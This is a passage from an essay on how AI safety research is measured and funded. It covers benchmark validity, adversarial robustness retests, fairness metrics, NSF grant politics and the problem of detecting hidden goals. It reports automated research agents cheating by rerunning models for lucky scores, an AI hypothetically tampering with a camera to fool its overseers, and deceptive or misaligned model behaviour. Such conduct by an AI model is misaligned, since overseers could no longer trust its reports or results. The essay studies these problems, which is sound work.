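The choice of formula can decide whether a score tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. For a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, their expression simplifies to

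(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures calibration. The second mostly rewards accuracy.

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always reports 80% confidence. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A second model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, so its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better score because it is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration part alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. Researchers can therefore keep a benchmark and fix its metric, which takes far less work than building a new test.

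### Limits of the safetywashing study

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for current models. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

The sample is also small. With 26 models, a correlation generally has to be stronger than about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The −28.4% for GCG jailbreaks and the −37.3% for BBQ Ambiguous are therefore compatible with no relationship. The 82.2% for ETHICS is clearly high, but its likely range is about 63% to 92%. Many of the models came from the same few families, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

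A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave each model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. Properties with a high correlation can still be important. For example, people are better off with an AI system that gets its facts right. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should leave such properties alone, because ordinary development is likely to improve them anyway.

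The study's most far-reaching conclusion is that alignment theory, which reasons from possible dangers to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research on safety. Part of its evidence is that two alignment benchmarks had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capabilities. But both benchmarks reward answers that people or AI judges prefer. Someone worried about a hidden goal would expect a capable model with such a goal to do well on them, so a high score does little to show whether a model has one. The study also couldn't assess the research for which critics most want more money, because it left out transparency and planted backdoors, which had no well-established benchmarks.

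Ren and colleagues suggest that grant applications encourage safetywashing, because researchers can win funding by describing capability work as safety work. They don't estimate how often this happens. A funder could ask applicants to report the capabilities correlation of any benchmark they plan to use, which would take little work for common tests. Applicants studying a problem with no benchmark would have nothing to report, and the funder would have to avoid treating that as a weakness.

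### Most safety benchmarks test for known failures

Even a benchmark that is independent of capability can cover the wrong dangers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand and found that 170 (81%) test for a predefined risk with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure. Five apply well-documented problems from other parts of machine learning, and only two look for failures that nobody predicted.

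Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a fixed set of tasks can hardly test for something its designers haven't thought of. People often look for surprises by probing a model freely and writing up what they find, and a count of benchmarks may miss that work. The 81% therefore describes the tests, not how much safety research goes to known risks. Yu and colleagues also say their counts show rough trends rather than exact quantities.

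Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted after cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It added tests for those behaviours only after the incidents, including a hacking exercise with a setup error that leaves no permitted way to succeed. The new tests should help catch the same failure if it happens again.

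Scoring is crude as well. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. A rude joke and instructions for making a poison can then each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by that frequency:

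| Request to Claude 3 Haiku | Refused | Share of real requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 900 |

Judging by the refusal rates, the model fails about seven times as often on sexual content, but the estimated number of failures is about 800 times as large. (The last column follows their formula, which gives a higher figure for sexual content than their own table does.) Neither column accounts for severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm may matter more than many of the others.

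These are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A safety benchmark can lose validity at two steps, which often occur when its designers turn an idea such as "harm" into prompts and then turn the answers into a number. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score needn't halve the harm to users. A large improvement in the score is good evidence for a funder only if somebody has checked both steps.

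### The case for shared tests

A shared test lets outside researchers check a claim. Without one, a team can choose the examples on which its method looks best, and readers have to trust its judgement. In the safetywashing study, Ren and colleagues ran other people's benchmarks on a common set of models and showed that some of the safety labels were misleading. They couldn't have done this with private demonstrations, and much of the evidence against safety benchmarks exists because their makers published them.

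Free benchmarks also let outsiders compete. A student with no famous supervisor can download the data and beat a well-funded laboratory, which is harder when researchers need an invitation to study someone's system. This advantage shrinks when reviewers demand experiments on models that only companies can afford to run. But peer review without scores also favours established researchers, and a score at least gives an unknown researcher some evidence to cite.

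Comparability is the hardest benefit to replace. If one team reports that its method halves harmful answers on its own questions, and another reports a two-thirds cut on different questions, nobody knows which method is better. A common test settles that narrow question, and other researchers can stop working on the weaker method.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians would have kept the test questions secret, because people who see their scores repeatedly can adjust their methods to the test. Suppose 150 teams each test a method with a true score of 90% on the same 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 93.5% on average, despite being no better than the rest. In practice, methods tend to fail on many of the same questions, so the winner's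 advantage is smaller. Machine-learning researchers put their tests on the internet anyway, and the field made rapid progress.

That record is strongest where the score measures something close to what people want. A speech recogniser that makes fewer mistakes on varied recordings is nearly always better, but a chatbot that refuses more prompts on a list isn't necessarily safer, because the next user may ask for something not on it. The common task method can therefore support a broad programme of safety research only as far as its designers can make the score closely reflect the danger.

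### When AI systems do the benchmark work

A score lets outsiders check a method, and it also lets an AI system improve one without waiting for human judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, social bias and invented claims. An earlier system, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

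For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and the others' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. A monitoring system checked the code, and the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and then the agent started again.

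The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 40% to 70% therefore closes half the gap. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the program combined their results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If any benchmark showed no improvement, the whole score was zero. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

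The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. In all ten cases, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This supports critics of single leaderboards, but it also gives defenders a remedy, which is to test the same failure in several unrelated ways.

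Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the researchers attempted, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

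Even that comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't use scores to revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let AI systems search for promising methods and then refine what the systems find.

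An agent used about $4 of AI services an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost at most $960, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher who worked the full eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. If the method works outside the laboratory that built it, funders have less reason to spend a three-year grant on raising scores on existing tests, and more reason to pay for new tests or for work on problems that have no tests.

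The agents showed some familiar habits of benchmark research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only ideas that an AI judge rated novel. This improved results in open-ended tests for power seeking but worsened them for sycophancy. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor that looked for cheating was itself a Claude model, so it may have missed some.

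Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight, which is hard to score, and say that agents have nothing to improve against without a benchmark. They also warn that capability may advance faster than alignment because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, automation could widen the gap between tractable and hard problems even if funders changed nothing.

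One of their proposed remedies is a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. That would shorten the first steps in developing a benchmark from months to perhaps days. Someone would still have to notice the failure first, and if a model has a hidden goal, they might have no examples to start from.

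## Robustness and fairness research

Critics of safety funding often cite robustness and fairness as areas where researchers publish many papers and raise benchmark scores without making anyone much safer. Both areas are old enough that researchers have retested many published claims about robustness and closely examined the data behind fairness papers. Their work provides some evidence of whether better scores meant better systems.

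### Small changes to a picture

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a good classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Much of the robustness research since then has been on a strict version of this problem, in which an attacker may change each of a picture's colour values (which run from 0 to 255) by at most 8. The attacker wins if the classifier then gives a wrong label.

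A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Calculating this exactly is generally impractical (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so testers run attacks and count the pictures still labelled correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly, and an attack then succeeds on 2,500 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 65%, because a stronger attack might succeed on more pictures. Testing a defence with a weak attack therefore overstates its robustness.

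The standard way to train a robust classifier is to solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the settings of the classifier f. δ is a change to the picture, which ordinary training leaves out, and it may shift each colour value by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The inner step finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer step picks the settings that keep this loss low on average.

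With two invented choices of settings, the two kinds of training disagree:

| Settings | Average loss on unaltered pictures | Average loss after the worst permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training prefers A, and min-max training prefers B, even though B is worse on the pictures most people would show it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, made this formulation standard. The paper points out that it gives researchers a clear goal and a way to measure how close they are, both of which suit conference papers. The usual test set, CIFAR-10, consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. Answers can be scored automatically, and a new training technique that adds half a point counts as a result. The website RobustBench counted more than 2,000 papers on the topic by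 late 2020, and a later version of its accompanying paper, by Croce and colleagues, put the number above 3,000.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Many of those papers reported progress that didn't exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defenses from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR conference, each said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven of the nine disrupted the standard tests without making the classifier much harder to fool. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. They published the results in February, before the conference took place.

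Madry's method was one of the two without the flaw. It still labelled 47% of images correctly under the new attacks, and its claims held up. The retest excluded two defences with mathematical proofs.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2017, almost no paper had tested its defence against an attack designed for it. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. All thirteen defences still lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most added no robustness. The researchers behind twelve of the defences accepted the result, and those behind the thirteenth didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to cover a range of ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was worthless.

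In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) says he expected the answer to be yes. He was most worried that the new defences failed in the same way as the old ones, despite long arguments in the papers that they had avoided the known mistake. One of his explanations is that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no incentive to try hard to break it, because a broken defence isn't publishable. He doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but good tests take time and nobody requires them. Similarly, in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, labs that skip careful checks publish more.

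Reviewing was the other weak point. Each of the big conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on new defences, and few reviewers knew how to test one. As a hypothetical example, if half the reviewers could test a defence and each paper got three reviewers at random, one paper in eight, or about nine out of 75, would have no reviewer who could test it.

Carlini's account supports the critics' view that rewards for publication filled the literature with false claims, but it contradicts their prediction that those rewards produce timid, incremental work. He saw reviewers reject papers with modest claims and accept papers that promised protection against everything. He would have preferred people to do "something incremental, well". A funder who responded to the critics by asking for bolder proposals could have made the overclaiming worse.

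### What the RobustBench scores show

RobustBench, which started in 2020, was partly a response to these failures. Its maintainers test each submitted classifier themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They exclude types of defence that the attacks can't assess reliably, and they invite outsiders to try to lower the scores with other attacks. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the ranking against some effective defences.

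*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest AutoAttack score so far on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, by Amini and colleagues. The second-highest score in the table below is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Classifier | Year | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | – | 0.00% |
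| Madry's method | 2017 | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 2020 | 65.87% |
| Best in early 2021 | 2021 | 66.56% |
| Best in 2023 | 2023 | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 75.28% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. Besides AutoAttack scores, RobustBench records the worst result from any other attack, which is probably why the classifier with the highest AutoAttack score isn't first.

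These gains are much more believable than the early ones because independent evaluators measured them. They were also slow. The best score rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 9 over the next four years. Bunzel's 2026 count of 98 classifiers includes none from after 2024.

Some of the rise came from more data. In October 2020, the best classifier trained with extra images scored 65.87%. The best one trained without them, which had the same architecture and appeared in the same month, scored 57.14%. Most papers didn't contribute to the rise. In RobustBench's table from late 2020, at least fifteen defences from 2019 and 2020 score lower than Madry's method from 2017, and eleven of these had appeared at major conferences. A few had other aims, such as faster training. But three defences scored below 1%, barely better than no defence.

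To estimate how high the score could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips then available. This is hundreds of millions of times as many calculations as their own best classifier needed.

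They also showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled this classifier. From this small test, they estimate that people would score about 90% too, because roughly one altered picture in ten no longer matches its label. A reasonable person may now see a different animal in a picture labeled as a horse, for example. Above 90%, then, a classifier would lose points for giving the same answer as a person. Fixing this means changing the rules so that attackers have to preserve a picture's original meaning.

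### The accuracy that robustness costs

Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy on unaltered pictures, but rarely include an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for 98 robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. They averaged 87.5% on unaltered pictures, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. Bunzel had to use a similar design for more than half of them, but the gap was 7.9 points for the rest, which had an exact match.

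The classifier by Amini and colleagues labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary one. It therefore makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Whether this is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that the ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, and that a fraction q of pictures are attacked. The two make equally many mistakes when

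99.5 × (1 − q) = 93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.28 × q

which gives q ≈ 7%. Below that, the ordinary classifier is right more often. A bank that loses a fortune on each successful attack would accept the cost at a much lower rate of attack, while an app that names garden birds probably never would. The benchmark score can't settle the question for either of them, though a paper that reported the ordinary baseline would help.

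### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that papers on defences mostly study "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security problem. In the standard game, the attacker must start from a picture chosen by someone else and make a change that nobody would notice, but few real attackers face both limits.

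Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on his side and will put up with it. A classifier that resists changes of 8 steps per colour value offers no guarantee against either change. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism, because those researchers had thought about what the attacker wanted. They also accept that people may study small changes for reasons other than security.

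Croce and colleagues agree that resisting small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They add that methods from this work have helped elsewhere, for instance in making classifiers easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), guidelines that Carlini helped write, gives a scientific reason to study robustness. Classifiers that outperform people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing on altered ones, so robustness measures something about machine learning that accuracy misses. Ren and colleagues reported a negative correlation between capability and scores on a test with altered pixels, which fits this view.

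Both replies justify research on the small-change problem, but they don't justify calling a better CIFAR-10 score a security improvement, as many papers did. Gilmer and colleagues seem right to object to that claim.

### From pictures to chatbots

Robustness researchers have since moved to language models, where attackers are clearly real. This might have answered Gilmer's objection, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, which ICML accepted for its 2026 conference, that the move has made progress harder to see. The paper's four authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on the earlier retests.

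Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers agreed on what counted as an attack and as success. Researchers now also try to stop chatbots from giving "harmful" answers, but harm has no formal definition. Attackers can enter any text, and some can also retrain the model. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may be impossible to repeat a few months later.

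The term "unlearning" has changed meaning. It used to mean removing the influence of one piece of training data, and exact methods existed for doing so. For language models, it often means removing everything a model knows about a subject, such as biological weapons, without harming its knowledge of biology. There is no precise way to tell when a model has met this goal.

Rando and colleagues set out several counterarguments. Researchers may finally be working on the right problem, which may look harder because it is real. Newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones, and the several layers of protection that companies put around their models may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers help, but worry that outsiders can't test them properly. They also think the improvement is in typical cases, and that a determined attacker can still get harmful answers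 from most models.

They advise researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance the science. For scientific work, they recommend small, well-defined problems. They argue that researchers who can't solve a precise toy problem after ten years have little hope of solving a vague real one. This recommendation is nearly the opposite of Gilmer's complaint, and it comes from people who have seen many defences fail.

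The shift to language models also fits poorly with the account given by critics of benchmark culture. Their account suggests that researchers would stay with a problem that came with a free dataset and a public ranking, but many left it for one where scores are much less reliable. This doesn't prove they were idealistic, since they may have left because the ranking had become hard to climb or because reviewers found chatbots more exciting. Still, convenience of measurement can't have been their only concern.

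The strongest argument for robustness research is that it is useful now. A company that doesn't want its model to help with a cyberattack has to make sure users can't talk the model out of refusing, and most of the people who know how to test this learned by working on image models. As the first section mentioned, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in early tests of this kind, and OpenAI could notice the difference because the tests exist. No publication metric recorded the spread of attacking one's own defence, a practice found in hardly any paper in 2017, but it is arguably worth more to safety than the thirty points gained on CIFAR-10.

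### Two definitions of a fair decision

Fairness research also starts from formulas, but here people disagree about which formula to use. Demographic parity requires a system to approve people at the same rate in every group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares people with the same true outcome across groups. A lending system meets this standard if both groups have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't. The gap in the first section's bank example concerns only the first condition, since it is measured among applicants who would repay.

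Suppose 1,000 people in each group apply for a loan. In group A 50% would repay, and in group B 20% would. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share approved of those who would repay | 100% | 100% |
| Share approved of those who wouldn't | 0% | 0% |

The predictor satisfies equalized odds but has a parity gap of 30 points. The bank could close the gap by approving 35% of each group, but it would then turn away 150 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 150 people in group B who wouldn't repay. This would also violate equalized odds, because the bank would approve 70% of good applicants in group A and all of those in group B. Any shared approval rate between 20% and 50% leads to at least 300 mistakes, and the rate determines how they are divided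 between the groups.

Nobody can tell from the formulas whether 50% and 20% are the right starting figures. Group B might repay less often because employers discriminate against its members, or the bank's records might be misleading because the bank rarely lent to the group before. Someone who believes either explanation has a good reason to prefer parity.

Real predictors make mistakes, and this creates another conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that a group's rate of wrong approvals depends on how common repayment is in it:

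wrong approval rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where p is the share who would repay, v is the share of approvals that turn out well and t is the share of good applicants approved. If v is 80% and t is 60% in both groups, the bank wrongly approves 15% of the bad applicants in group A and under 4% of those in group B. An approval is equally reliable in both groups, yet the error rates differ by a factor of four.

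This work responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people in one Florida county who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. These statements could both be true because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending.

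### Three old datasets

Many fairness researchers tested their methods on the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 200 datasets from the fairness literature and identified Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the three most popular.

Adult comes from an American census survey of 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data, which ProPublica collected, record arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood makes its residents look more dangerous. German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s. Its usual version has mistakes in its labels, and one category combines single men with women who aren't single, so researchers who used it to compare men and women were often comparing groups that weren't divided by sex.

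In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt the census data and found that the $50,000 income threshold distorted results. About a quarter of Americans in the survey earned more than that in 1994, but only around one in nine women and one in eight Black people did. A classifier could therefore be right about most women and Black people by always predicting a low income. Moving the threshold changed both the size of the fairness gap and how well methods for closing it appeared to work. The researchers also released new datasets covering every state over several years, and found that results from one state often did not hold in another.

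Hundreds of papers had used Adult by then. Their methods may still be sound, and a mathematical proof doesn't depend on the data at all. But a smaller gap on Adult was a result about one question from one year, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the method would help a bank today. The broken defences in robustness research scored well because researchers had tested them badly, whereas fairness researchers could measure everything correctly and still learn little, because the data weren't about any decision that anyone was making.

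### What the formulas leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that better data would fix only part of this. They criticize the habit of treating fairness as a property of a piece of software. For example, a judge may follow a risk score for some defendants and ignore it for others. The sentences could then be unfair even if the score passed every test, and a study that examined only the software's output would miss the unfairness.

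"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes several mistakes in fairness research. Programmers like to reuse code, but what counts as fair in hiring may not be fair in court. People also disagree about what is fair and change their minds, which a fixed formula can't capture. Introducing a tool can change how the people around it behave. Researchers can also overlook that sometimes the best answer is to build nothing.

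They advise studying the people and institutions as well as the software. This takes months of fieldwork and may produce no table of scores, much like the projects of the researchers who complained in the interviews described earlier. Of all fairness research, this work most resembles the hard problems of alignment, because the important part is the easiest to leave out of a standard paper. The resemblance is limited, though, because a researcher can watch how a judge uses a score in court but has no comparable setting in which to look for an AI system's hidden goal.

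### Harms that people could already see

Fairness research still addresses a real problem. American law has banned discrimination in lending and hiring for about half a century. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 included a simple metric, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. In the loan example, the ratio is 20/50, or 40%.

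Measurement has also exposed harms that nobody had noticed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

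*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies released improved versions within months.

Both studies used simple comparisons of error rates or outcomes, so the tools of fairness research work. But the researchers had to get hospital records or build a new set of photographs, and then apply the tools to products in use. Beating an earlier method on the Adult dataset takes much less effort and adds a similar line to a publication list. The critics have a good case against that kind of paper, but a weaker one against fairness research as a whole, since the studies that did the most good were just as easy to count as publications once they were finished.

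### The NSF and Amazon programme

Between 2019 and 2022, NSF ran a grant programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, which paid part of the cost but, according to Amazon Science, had no role in choosing the winners. The call for the third and last round, in 2021, shows that NSF knew about the criticisms above. In it, NSF wrote that computer scientists had largely focused on statistical metrics, that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the choice between them should involve groups such as policy makers and the justice system.

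The same call required the lead researcher to be an expert in computer science and every project to show computational innovation. It listed a proof that two fairness criteria conflict as an example of a suitable contribution. Social scientists were welcome, but a sociologist who wanted to study how judges use risk scores couldn't have led a project. The call therefore pushed applicants towards publishable computer science, though it didn't mention papers or citations.

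NSF expected to make 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million each, for up to three years. In 2022, it announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, or about $730,000 each. Some project titles, such as "Advancing Optimization for Threshold-Agnostic Fair AI Systems", suggest work on methods. Others name a setting, including juvenile courts, graduate admissions and the care of critically ill patients. The titles suggest that not all the money went to small improvements on old datasets, but they are weak evidence of what the teams did. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the budgets in NSF's public records leave out Amazon's share, so spending totals based on them will be too low.

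### When the topic became the problem

A team that won a three-year award in 2022 would have needed new funding in 2025, and by then the federal government opposed much of the subject. In April, NSF said it had ended awards that didn't match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. In June, a federal judge in California reversed some of the cuts by ordering NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers.

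Fairness research was politically vulnerable because its papers compare people by race and sex. The 2021 call had encouraged proposals from institutions that serve "underrepresented groups", a phrase that could attract unwelcome attention four years later. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing institute, had removed "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In April, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Fairness metrics are most useful as evidence in such cases.

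The draft NSF rules described earlier would make such cuts easier to repeat, since the agency could end awards when its priorities change. It is hard to say how much fairness research has shrunk, because a count of cancelled grants would miss researchers who never applied and those who now call the same project "reliability across user populations".

Politics now seems to matter more than metrics in deciding whether a fairness project can easily get federal funding in the United States. Fairness research still has its datasets, formulas and conferences, and it is as likely as ever to produce a checkable result within three years, but being easy to measure did not keep its funding safe. The critics' account is better at explaining what form research takes once a funder has accepted the topic than at explaining which topics funders accept.

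The government also still values measurement. A July 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are free of ideological bias, which creates demand for tests of political slant. Such a test can ask a chatbot matching questions about two parties and compare the answers, much as fairness researchers compare two groups of borrowers. It will raise the same questions about what the score leaves out. In its AI plan from the same month, the government called for investment in robustness, interpretability, and methods for controlling AI systems. The last two are much closer to the problems that the critics say funders neglect.

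## Detecting hidden goals

To test a method for detecting hidden goals, researchers need some systems they know have such a goal and others they know don't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

Researchers looking for hidden goals are interested in strategic deception, a system's sustained attempt to make someone believe something false to bring about some result. A system with a hidden goal would probably have to do this to keep the goal hidden. AI models often say false things, but they can do so for many reasons. A stick insect misleads predators without intending anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens doors. To find out whether the dog is trying to fool its owner, you would have to see whether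 it changes tactics when the owner looks sceptical. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just reacting to the name.

Role-playing can also look like dishonesty. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is told to be a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

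The best evidence of a hidden goal is currently a model's written reasoning, because today's models tend to write out a plan to deceive before they carry it out. But a detector tested only on those cases might miss a model that doesn't write its plan down, which is the kind people worry about most.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, explains why questioning a system may not help. It sets out the problem that Alice abandons in Wentworth's story. In the paper's main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

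Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The two videos could look identical. The system must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

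The obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on simple cases where people know the truth. An honest reporter would translate the system's knowledge into human terms, but a reporter could also work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that. If people judge the simple cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the scores don't favour the honest one. If the trainers mislabel five of 1,000 questions, the honest reporter scores 995 and the one that imitates people scores 1,000. The two also give different answers when a plan can fool the person watching, but then nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

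Christiano and colleagues approached this as a game. A "builder" proposes a method of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because the researchers wanted a method that works even in the worst case. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

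Critics say grant renewals discourage this kind of research, but other researchers soon found a way to run experiments on the problem.

### Planting the answer

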